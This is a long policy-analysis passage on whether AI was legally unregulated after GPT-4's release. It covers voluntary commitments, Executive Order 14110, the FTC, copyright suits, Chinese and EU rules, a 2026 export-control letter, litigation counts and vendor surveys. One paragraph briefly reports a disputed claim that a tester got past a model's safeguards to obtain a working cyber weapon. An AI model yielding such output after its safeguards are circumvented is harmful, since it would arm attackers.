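On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and let anyone who has them run a copy. Eight more companies joined in September. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already released, a group that the document said included GPT-4, so they did not cover GPT-4 itself.

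The commitments carried no penalty. The FTC might have charged a company with deception for breaking them, but the company could have avoided this by announcing that it no longer kept them. The FTC brought no such case in the period.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made some disclosure compulsory. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), a company had to report:

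- its training plans, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, and how it guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about twelve days at full capacity to reach 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so if they are right, a company could have trained a model with as much computation as GPT-4 without reporting it.

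The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum from the legal think tank LawAI, traces the reporting duty to section 705, which lets the president gather information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of defence industries, including one of the AI sector in 1994. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for shortages of physical goods and that Biden had no authority for parts of the order. LawAI thought the main public arguments against the duty were weak but conceded that collecting reports indefinitely in peacetime was unusual. No company sued, so no court ruled on the dispute.

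Commerce said on social media that it was requiring reports by 29 January 2024, but it published no details at the time. That September it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but the rule never took effect. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*), ending the duty after about a year.

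While it was in force, the requirement obliged developers to report to the Commerce Department but not to seek its approval. If a developer's testers found that its new model gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the company had to send Commerce the result and describe any safeguards it had added. It could then release the model immediately, because the order set no safety standard for release and gave Commerce no power to delay a launch. The order also did not clearly require anyone to run tests. Until the government had written guidance on testing, a company had to report the results of any relevant tests it had conducted, so a company that had conducted none had no results to report. By contrast, the licensing agency that Altman had proposed could have refused a developer a licence.

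The reports still had some value, because officials who learned of the nerve agent result could have pressed the company in private, asked Congress for a law or looked for another statute to use.

### The complaint to the FTC

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), Rotenberg's think tank, tried to use Section 5 to obtain something like an approval requirement. On 30 March 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4's release, it asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of the model. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety" and complained that it had not been independently assessed before release. Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's published accounts of the model's flaws. CAIDP also asked the FTC to require an independent assessment, set up a way to report incidents and write baseline rules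 for generative AI.

The complaint relied on two international statements of principle, one of which says that institutions should deploy an AI system only after adequate evaluation. It described them as "established public policies", a phrase from the FTC Act. This was a weak point in the legal argument, because the Act allows the FTC to use such policies only as supporting evidence, never as the primary basis for calling a practice unfair. The centre still had to show that GPT-4 had caused substantial injury or was likely to, and two weeks after the release most of the dangers it listed were predictions. In *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023), a note to clients, the law firm O'Melveny doubted that the FTC could grant everything the complaint asked for, and expected that whatever the agency could do would take too long to pause the model.

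In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. *The Washington Post* published the 20-page document on 13 July. The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive practices on privacy and data security, or had harmed consumers, including by damaging their reputations. It asked where the training data came from, how the company tested its models and what it did about their false statements about real people. It also asked about the March bug that had exposed users' chat titles. The FTC did not say that the complaint had prompted the investigation.

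By the end of 2024 the FTC had announced no charges, and OpenAI had kept selling its models. Italy's privacy regulator, by contrast, had obtained changes to ChatGPT within a month. In September 2025 the FTC sent new questions to OpenAI and six other companies about chatbots that act as companions, but it did so under its power to conduct studies, which does not require suspicion of wrongdoing.

LawAI thought the FTC could in theory do more under Section 5. If a developer released a model without following accepted safety practices, the FTC could seek outside audits, as it had in its data security settlements. This might come to resemble a licensing system, applied one company at a time. But LawAI saw little sign that the FTC wanted this role, and its memorandum cited commentators who considered Section 5 an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.

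### Copyright

Private copyright suits put more pressure on model developers than the FTC did. Artists sued Stability AI, an image generator company, in January 2023. Novelists and other writers sued OpenAI and Meta that summer, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December, alleging that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles almost word for word.

American copyright owners can sue without waiting for an agency, which consumers cannot do under Section 5. If they registered the work in time, they do not have to prove any loss, because a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer that copied 100,000 registered books without permission would face at least $75 million in damages and in principle as much as $15 billion. These awards create the same incentive to sue as the fixed sums for unlawful robocalls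 and face scans.

The developers' main defence was fair use, which allows some copying without permission, especially if it serves a new purpose. By the end of 2024 no court had decided whether it covered the training of a generative model. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair, but that the company had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, though it did not have to destroy any model. Two days after Alsup's ruling another judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta against a group of authors, but he said the authors had made the wrong arguments and that training on books without permission would often be unlawful.

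A developer in 2023 could therefore lose a great deal of money over its training data, so the claim that no law covered model training is false. But copyright restricts a model's output only when that output copies someone's work. A company that trained only on licensed text could release a model that explained how to culture anthrax, and no author would have a copyright claim.

### China and the European Union

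Five months after GPT-4's release, China became the first large country with rules in force specifically for services like ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act came later and is broader.

| | US executive order | China's interim measures | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2024 to January 2025 | From 15 August 2023 | Duties on models from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
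| Main duties | Report training plans, security and test results | Lawful training data and content; security assessment and filing for services that can sway public opinion | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data; for the largest models, risk evaluation and incident reports |
| Power over release | None | Officials can withhold the filing | No approval, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

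The last step in China's measures, called a filing, works in practice as approval before release. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the authorities had cleared it. By the end of 2024 the national regulator had accepted 302 services. Under the test set out in a technical standard of February 2024, the developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer.

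This shows that officials can examine a chatbot before release, but the standard mostly covers dangers other than the ones Tegmark had in mind. Its first category of unacceptable content covers anything that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. Others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of individual rights. An American licensing agency would breach the First Amendment if it copied the political part, and if it copied only the method, it would still have to work out how to test whether a chatbot gives help with pathogens.

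The EU had been writing its AI law since April 2021, and O'Melveny noted that legislators were still arguing over how to treat generative AI when GPT-4 appeared. The original proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, which worked badly for models with no single use. The final text, adopted in 2024, added separate duties for general-purpose models. GPT-4 probably exceeds the threshold for the stricter duties, which is 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, but models already on the European market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

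The Act does not require approval either. Developers evaluate their own models and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that one will cross the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to report serious incidents may be narrow. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and concludes that "serious harm to property" seems to mean damage to physical objects. A purely digital break-in might not count, although the Commission tries to avoid this problem in its guidelines on models.

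### The export control letter of June 2026

The United States still had no licensing law for models in the summer of 2026, when the Commerce Department used a 2018 statute to force two models off the market. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's newest and most powerful models. The requirement also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

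Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce said it feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. The two sides disagreed about the facts behind that fear. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow loophole that exposed a few minor flaws, all of which were already known and could be found with other public models.

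On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). DW reported that the department lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a Commerce regulation that allows the department to inform a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. These "is informed"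 letters take effect immediately, without public consultation.

Whether either ground covered ordinary users depends on what Anthropic was exporting. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export. Commerce might answer that an AI model is different because a rival can train a copy on its replies to a huge number of questions, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a parallel that counts against this argument. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

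Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. This argument seems better, but it would justify controlling only certain answers, whereas the letter restricted whole models. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the letter, which Anthropic had obeyed within hours.

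The episode probably changed how companies release models. On 26 June OpenAI said it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, a decision that Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed to pressure from the administration. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary scheme for showing advanced models to officials early, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as stopping short of licensing. But a developer that has watched Commerce shut down a competitor's product has a strong reason to volunteer, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October the administration had still not published the scheme's terms, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

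### Could Commerce have done this in 2023?

Both legal grounds existed when OpenAI released GPT-4. Commerce had already used the same kind of letter in August 2022 to stop the chipmaker Nvidia from selling certain AI chips to China and Russia without a licence. OpenAI would presumably have had as much trouble as Anthropic sorting its users by nationality, so a letter in March 2023 could have cut off Americans' access to GPT-4 too.

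Commerce would have had more trouble supplying the facts in 2023. In 2026 Mayer Brown thought that reports of the models' offensive abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them, gave Commerce a factual basis for its fears about foreign intelligence services. GPT-4 was much weaker. OpenAI judged that it could lower the cost of some steps in a cyberattack, such as tricking people into giving up information. Officials would also have had to discover the danger themselves, since no reporting duty existed until January 2024. The opinions on remote software were as much of an obstacle in 2023 as in 2026. In its 2024 memorandum LawAI said that Commerce could "in theory" use export controls to license models, but its short answer was that existing law could not support a full licensing system.

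Export law is also a poor substitute for a safety review. It restricts access by foreigners, so a company that could verify nationality could have kept selling a dangerous model to Americans. A licensing agency would need criteria and a procedure, but the June letter set no safety standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

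Finally, the regulations generally exempt anything a company has published without restrictions. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023 for anyone to download, and no licence requirement could have recalled the copies after that. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights on servers it controlled, so the government probably had a way to stop people using that model in 2023, though it would have been legally doubtful and nobody seems to have considered it.

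## How much of the harm reached a court or a regulator

A single case, such as Moffatt's against Air Canada, can show that a law covers AI but not how often anyone uses that law. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) and two colleagues tried to count AI disputes in US federal courts. They searched the government's online archive of federal court opinions, the documents in which judges explain their rulings, for those that used "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in the first ten pages. The search, last run on 25 April 2026, found 727 opinions. One researcher read them all, consulting the others about doubtful ones, and dropped 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. That left 559, the oldest from 2006.

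The team worked out seven topics by hand and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sort most of the opinions. To check the sorting, two people coded a random 50 opinions themselves. Agreement on the topics was high, with a kappa of 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a random 50 would contain only about two discrimination opinions, so the check is weak for the rarest topics.

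| Subject | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share of the 342 not about AI in litigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used in the litigation itself | 217 | 38.8% | |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Discrimination and equity | 22 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Competition | 18 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

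Yu and Hutson also give a second set of percentages, based on 469 opinions. In that set, AI in litigation accounts for 27.08 per cent, or 127 opinions, rather than 217. The other six counts are the same in both sets, so the totals differ by 90 opinions about AI in litigation. Yu and Hutson do not explain the difference. The count of 342 opinions on the other topics is safer to use.

Most opinions in the largest category concern people who filed chatbot-written text in court. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge relied on a decades-old rule about checking court filings. Such rulings show that general law could deal with generative AI quickly, but they mostly protect courts rather than the public.

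### Who sued whom

Individuals were the plaintiffs in 150 of the 342 opinions, companies in 138, investors in 23 and government bodies in 21. Companies were the defendants in 265. Many of the disputes were between businesses. In 96 of the 135 intellectual property opinions, the owner of an AI system sued another owner or a company that used AI, typically over a patent or a trade secret. People or firms affected by an AI system sued its owner in only 29 of those 135, as when music publishers accused Anthropic of training on their lyrics. Of the 342 opinions, 136 did not identify the kind of AI involved.

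Complaints about what an AI system did to someone fall mainly under data protection, harmful conduct and discrimination, which together have 103 opinions over twenty years. Even that figure overstates the number of such complaints, since the harmful conduct cases include a company's claim that a customer used its AI service without paying. Another harmful conduct case is closer to what campaigners had in mind. Uber's software allegedly rated a passenger's ride as high-risk for sexual assault, but the company neither warned her nor changed the driver, who assaulted her.

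Yu and Hutson also sorted the parties by their relation to the AI. In discrimination opinions, the people affected sued businesses that used AI 14 times and owners of AI systems seven times. They sued owners more often in data protection opinions (26 to 14) and harmful conduct opinions (15 to 12). If "owner" is a fair proxy for developer, plaintiffs overall sued developers at least as often as deployers, though general law may fall more heavily on deployers.

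The number of opinions has more than doubled since 2023. Generative AI accounts for 44, 25 of them from 2025. Some of the overall growth probably comes from chatbot-written filings, and some from judges and lawyers now writing "artificial intelligence" where they might once have written "software". The oldest cases in the collection are fraud claims against a company called Quintus over its "artificial intelligence software".

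### What the search missed

A count of federal opinions misses some of the most important enforcement. Texas brought its face recognition case against Meta in state court. DoNotPay, Rytr and IntelliVision settled with the FTC without going to court, and many private suits settle before a judge rules on anything. George Washington University's database of AI litigation includes more of these cases because it lists suits rather than opinions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, uses the database to track lawsuits over generative AI.

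The search could also miss an opinion that used only the term "algorithm" or "automated decision system", as a judge might when describing a tenant score. But counting opinions inflates the total, because one lawsuit can produce several, as *Mobley v. Workday* has. The total also covers two decades, so it does not measure enforcement in 2023 and 2024 alone.

Yu and Hutson write that courts are addressing AI "in this vacuum", meaning the lack of a federal framework for AI. They then document hundreds of disputes that judges handled mostly with existing law. "Vacuum" accurately describes the lack of dedicated law, but it wrongly suggests that no law applied. The team began with a list of AI policy problems by the law professor Ryan Calo and found no litigation under one of its headings, safety and certification. This supports the claim about approval before release, since there was no general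 duty to certify AI that anyone could sue over.

### Cases that ended before the merits

Many plaintiffs never get a ruling on whether the AI harmed them. One obstacle is standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury of her own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

Neuhtah Opiotennione was 55 and looking for a flat around Washington, D.C. Property managers had aimed their Facebook advertisements at people aged 50 and under, so she did not see them, and she sued the managers. Her appeal (No. 21-1919) dates from 2021, and the Fourth Circuit ruled against her in March 2025. *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025) held that she had not shown a particular injury traceable to the managers. The court did not decide whether the targeting was unlawful discrimination, although the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Property Managers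 Not Liable for Age-Targeted Ads on Facebook* (2025) suggests that the managers won on that question. When the Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements, it did not have to produce a renter who had missed a flat.

Arbitration is a second obstacle. A customer who accepts a company's terms may have to take any complaint to a private arbitrator, usually alone, instead of a court. *Tesla scores Autopilot victory as judge rules owners must use arbitration* (Wiessner, 2023) describes a proposed class action by five Tesla owners who said the company had misled them about Autopilot. The judge sent four of them to arbitration because they had accepted such terms when they bought their cars on Tesla's website. The fifth had sued too late, according to Law360's *Judge Compels Arbitration Of Misleading ‘Self-Driving’ Claims Against Tesla* (2023). In August 2025 another judge certified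 a class action in the same litigation, but only for Californian buyers who were not bound by an arbitration clause.

A statute can also block a claim. Yu and Hutson cite *Force v. Facebook*, in which a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit over Facebook's algorithm recommending content linked to terrorist attacks, whether or not the algorithm had contributed to the harm.

Arnold and Musser blamed procedural barriers like these for the shortage of cases. Yu and Hutson say the barriers recur throughout the collection but do not count them, so the study does not show what share of the cases they ended. Yu and Hutson are also partly wrong about discrimination law. They write that Title VII often requires proof of intent, but the 1976 Supreme Court decision they cite is about the Constitution. Title VII allows claims based on disparate impact, so the requirement to prove intent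 falls mainly on people who sue public bodies under the Constitution.

### Lawsuits and reported incidents

To estimate how much harm never reaches court, Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI going wrong. One person matched the database's categories, as of March 2026, to the topics of the opinions. The shares of opinions below are out of all 469, as theirs are.

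| Category of incident | Share of incidents | Closest topic in the opinions | Share of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, failures and limitations of AI | 26.4% | None | |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.5% | Spread over three topics | |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 14.9% | Discrimination and equity | 4.7% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 8.5% | None | |
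| Privacy and security | 7.7% | Data protection | 9.2% |
| Devaluation of human work | 0.2% | Intellectual property | 28.8% |

Yu and Hutson conclude that outcomes in federal court depend less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. The last row supports this conclusion, since copyright owners have a clear right to sue and a voter misled by a fake video usually does not. The first row is weaker evidence, because a person hurt by an unreliable system would sue for negligence or product liability. Some of those incidents surely belong in the same row as the opinions on harmful conduct.

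Comparing percentages also has problems. A wave of patent suits would shrink the share of discrimination cases even if the number of discrimination cases stayed the same. The incidents come from around the world, while the opinions come from one country's federal courts. The percentages imply about 990 incidents, but the database had numbered 1,470 by the end of April 2026 (Atherton, 2026), so the comparison probably left out several hundred.

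The database cannot show whether anyone broke the law. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes its definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. One entry concerns a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. This counts as an incident even if nobody followed the advice, but a negligence claim would need an injury. Conversely, an employer's software could unlawfully reject women for years without any news coverage. NHTSA's investigators could rule out Tesla crashes in which the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was off, but the incident database has no investigators.

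The database's growth is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Reported incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*, but press interest in AI grew too. Atherton, who writes the database's reports, notes that additions come in clusters as editors work through older material. One recent batch included a cluster from Kosovo. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reasonably calls the database a "known floor" on the number of incidents, but the number of violations could be lower. MIT's tracker, which uses a language model to classify the incidents, labels 5 per cent as prohibited under the EU's AI Act and 26 per cent as high-risk. A high-risk system is legal if its maker meets the Act's conditions, so the high-risk label does not indicate an offence.

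*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 9,705 entries from three incident collections, along with one news article for each. The model could classify 6,893 entries by the response they reported. Of those, between 33.5 and 44.6 per cent, depending on the collection, mentioned legal or regulatory action, which is roughly a quarter to a third of all entries.

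This is more legal activity than the claim that AI was unregulated would suggest, but "action" here includes opening an investigation, arresting a scammer or passing a new law. The researchers warn that newspapers favour lawsuits over quiet engineering fixes, which inflates the figure. But the researchers mostly used the first article about each incident, so they would miss a suit filed a year later.

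*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 and found concrete harm in 90. In 74 there were sanctions or corrections, which included fines and lawsuits but also changes that developers made themselves. The researchers traced only eight incidents to governments, counting both gaps in the law and officials' own use of deepfakes. They blamed organisations far more often, for example for using data without consent or breaking existing law. They worked from short summaries and did not make legal findings, but they evidently did not see missing law as the usual cause.

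### What the agencies could handle

Agencies could bring cases that individuals cannot, if they had the staff. The FTC's January 2025 summary of its AI work names 24 companies it had acted against. Nine of the cases were mainly about careless handling of personal data and had little to do with AI, which leaves about 15 in three and a half years. The summary also mentions a complaint against Snap, whose chatbot, My AI, allegedly put young users at risk, but the FTC referred it to the Justice Department in January 2025, after the period in question. Duane Morris' *The FTC Issues Three New Orders Showing Its Increased 2024 Enforcement Activities* (2024) counts more loosely and reports at least two AI actions in 2023 and at least ten in 2024.

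The FTC brings few cases of any kind. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, analysed 67 FTC enforcement actions, mostly over privacy, from October 2018 to April 2024, or about one a month for the whole economy. The nine cases over AI claims and uses between August 2023 and December 2024 come to about one every two months, so the agency does not seem to have neglected AI compared with its other work.

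The FTC had 1,221 full-time employees in May 2025, Godoy reported for Reuters. The United States has more than six million firms with employees. Banks and some others are outside the FTC's reach, but that still leaves several thousand firms for each FTC employee, and many of those employees work on mergers. The privacy programme had 79 posts in 2023, according to *Reading the Tea Leaves in the FTC's 2024 Congressional Budget Request* (2023). That year the FTC asked Congress for $590 million and 1,690 staff, but its 2025 budget was about $426 million.

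According to USAFacts, the FTC's spending fell from $274 million in 1980 to $119 million in 2025, adjusted for inflation. These figures subtract the fees the agency collects, such as those companies pay when they report a planned merger, so they understate its resources. Other agencies are also stretched. The EEOC received about 81,000 discrimination charges in the 2023 fiscal year and filed 143 lawsuits.

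Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that he wanted to cut the FTC to about 1,100 people, roughly 15 per cent fewer than at the start of that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025). He thought that was enough, partly because the agency had moved away from writing rules. The FTC (2026) asked Congress the following April for $426.7 million and 1,183 posts.

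## Who spread the claim and what they stood to gain

In his April 2023 speech, Bedoya also said that the idea of AI being unregulated helped a "small subset of companies who are uninterested in compliance", according to MLex's *AI sets the global privacy agenda* (2023). He did not explain how, but a borrower who thinks no law covers the lender's software might not complain to the CFPB, and a company lawyer who wants to delay a launch for testing might have a harder time persuading managers who have read that there are no rules. Duball reported the phrase as an estimate of how few companies were breaking the law, but MLex quotes the whole sentence.

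Neither MLex nor MediaPost reports Bedoya naming a company that had used the idea this way. SafeRent, Workday and Air Canada made narrower arguments when they tried to escape liability in court, and none relied on AI being unregulated. SafeRent and Workday said their customers made the decisions, and Air Canada suggested its chatbot was responsible for itself. Bedoya was probably right about who would benefit if the public believed the claim, but the people who made it publicly mostly had other interests.

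### Campaigners

The Future of Life Institute, through Tegmark, and the think tank CNAS said in 2023 that advanced AI was unchecked or largely unregulated. Both mainly meant that nobody had to approve a model before release. Campaign groups need donors and attention, which are easier to attract to a problem that nobody is dealing with, though neither organization sold a product that a new law would have made more valuable.

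Groups with that interest did not all make the same claim. CAIDP also wanted new rules, but it began by using the FTC Act against OpenAI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large technology companies, told a House subcommittee on 18 October 2023 that AI systems were "not wholly novel". Kak (2023) wanted lawmakers to look separately at the data, computing infrastructure and labour behind AI and choose rules for each. Her view also suited the institute's aims, because people who see AI as a product of familiar companies are more likely to apply competition and privacy law to it.

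### AI companies and their investors

Altman asked for future models to be licensed and did not say that the law did not apply to ChatGPT. The security company Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* reported that week that he also cautioned the senators against excessive oversight. He was less keen on Europe's draft AI Act. *How Should AI Be Regulated To Ensure Cybersecurity Safeguards?*, an article from another security company, Portnox, quotes him as saying that the draft "would be over-regulating".

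A cynic would say that OpenAI wanted a licence that it could afford and small rivals could not, and no rules on how customers used its models. The same record fits a sincere belief that danger comes from a model's capability, so the law should start with the most powerful systems. Altman's statements are not enough to show which explanation is right, and both could be true.

At the first meeting of Schumer's AI Insight Forum, in September 2023, all the executives present raised their hands when he asked whether government needed to regulate AI. Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'*, contrasted this with a wave of warnings against regulation over the following days and concluded that the industry would rather "continue running free". But she quotes different people, including the investors Elad Gil and Bill Gurley and the head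 of Aisera, a smaller AI company. Gil thought regulation would send AI development abroad and favour the largest companies. Investors in start-ups would lose from a licensing system that OpenAI could accept, so the two groups had different interests and neither was necessarily being hypocritical.

Gil and Gurley opposed regulation but talked about it as something still to come. Like Altman, they were referring to the lack of dedicated law, but they wanted that lack to continue.

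### Legislators

Four senators were also arguing about a new statute, so none of them needed to decide whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covered an algorithm. Blumenthal and Durbin regretted that Congress had passed no law for AI. Ted Cruz argued in opening remarks at a Senate hearing that stifling innovation could let China get ahead. According to Lazzaro, Roger Marshall was content that the United States was leading.

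Legislators have a professional reason to call AI unregulated. A senator can put his name on an AI bill but gets little credit for finding money for more FTC investigators. Opponents of new laws had a reason to make the opposite claim. In 2023 Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of new technology rules, told the FTC's commissioners it was a "myth" that AI was unregulated. He was responding to lawmakers who "clamor for new laws", some of whom had proposed a new agency that week. Jung cited Khan and Bedoya, although they had made the point to warn companies.

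### The press

Journalists gain readers from novelty, and AI beyond the reach of the law is a more novel story than a lending statute from 1974. Duball reports that Bedoya complained in the speech about "breathless pieces" in the media, though he objected more to how they described the technology than to what they wrote about the law. Near the top, Lazzaro's article presents the industry as running free, but further down it describes AI as having tested "current laws" for years, in copyright, policing and home loans.

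The trade press also spread the claims of companies that sold security products. Security Magazine repeated the main figures of one vendor's survey almost word for word. Energy Monitor paired the same survey with an analyst's call for "robust laws". Technology sites published articles by vendors' executives and advisers. TechRadar labelled its article as the author's view. Such articles cost a publisher little, and they give the vendor the authority of a news site.

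### The market for AI security

Firms that sell security or governance products had the most direct commercial interest in the claim. Investors put about $130.7 million into AI security start-ups in the first three quarters of 2023, up from $122.2 million in all of 2022, according to Axios' *Inside the startup market trying to capitalize on AI security* (2023). The research firm Gartner expected the market for AI security and risk management to be worth only $150 million by 2025. Investors had put in about $253 million in 21 months, well over that forecast, and needed the market to grow quickly. A law requiring companies to secure or audit their AI would have helped it grow. However, the start-ups that talked to Axios attributed the rise in demand to ChatGPT and customers' awareness of the risks, not to expected regulation.

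### ExtraHop's survey

ExtraHop, a Seattle company, sells software that monitors traffic on corporate networks. In May 2023 it launched a feature to show which employees' devices were connecting to services such as ChatGPT and how much data they were sending. Its chief executive, Patrick Dennis, said in the announcement that until then customers had "no good way to assess the scope of this problem".

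Five months later the company published a survey of more than 1,200 IT and security leaders, which the polling firm Censuswide had run that autumn. ExtraHop's *New Data Suggests IT and Security Leaders are Ignorant to Generative AI* (2023) reported that 90 per cent of them wanted the government involved in some way. Of all respondents, 60 per cent favoured mandatory regulations and 30 per cent preferred government standards that businesses could adopt voluntarily.

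The 90 per cent figure therefore combines people who wanted binding rules with people who wanted optional ones. Four in ten did not choose binding rules. Support was lower among Australian respondents, 51 per cent of whom wanted mandatory regulations and 34 per cent voluntary standards, according to Security Solutions Media's *New Data Suggests Australian IT and Security Leaders Are Ignorant* (2023).

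The announcement does not explain how Censuswide found its respondents or how many came from each country. ExtraHop offered comparisons by industry and region in the full report, *The Generative AI Tipping Point*, which it used as marketing material. If the 1,200 were a random sample, the 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about three points. But a polling firm's respondents are not usually a random sample, and leaders who agree to answer questions about AI may worry about it more than others do.

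The question in ExtraHop's survey matters more than the sample. *Generative AI Survey Shows High Adoption, Low Security Awareness* (2023) reports that it asked "how involved the government should be in AI regulations", and that the popular answer was for the government to set clear regulations that businesses must follow. If the questionnaire used those words, "clear" made the option more attractive, since few managers would ask for unclear rules. The question also concerned what government should do, not what the law already required. A manager who knew the GDPR thoroughly could have chosen mandatory rules because nobody had explained how it applied to an employee pasting a customer list into ChatGPT. The survey is therefore evidence of demand for dedicated law, not evidence that respondents thought AI was unregulated, and ExtraHop's announcement did not say that it was.

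ExtraHop did have something to sell. It reported that fewer than half of the organisations had bought technology to monitor staff use of generative AI, and it advised readers to invest in tools that made this use visible. It also argued that firewalls were a poor substitute. A law requiring companies to audit their employees' use of AI would have brought it customers, but its advice did not depend on such a law, because it was telling companies to buy the tools straight away.

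### Other vendors' surveys

Trellix, another security company, published a similar survey, *The Mind of the CISO*, in May 2024. The research agency Vanson Bourne interviewed 500 chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's computer security. The data governance company Collibra commissioned a smaller survey, which ITPro described in *American tech workers want AI regulation*.

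| Sponsor | What it sells | Respondents | Result on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
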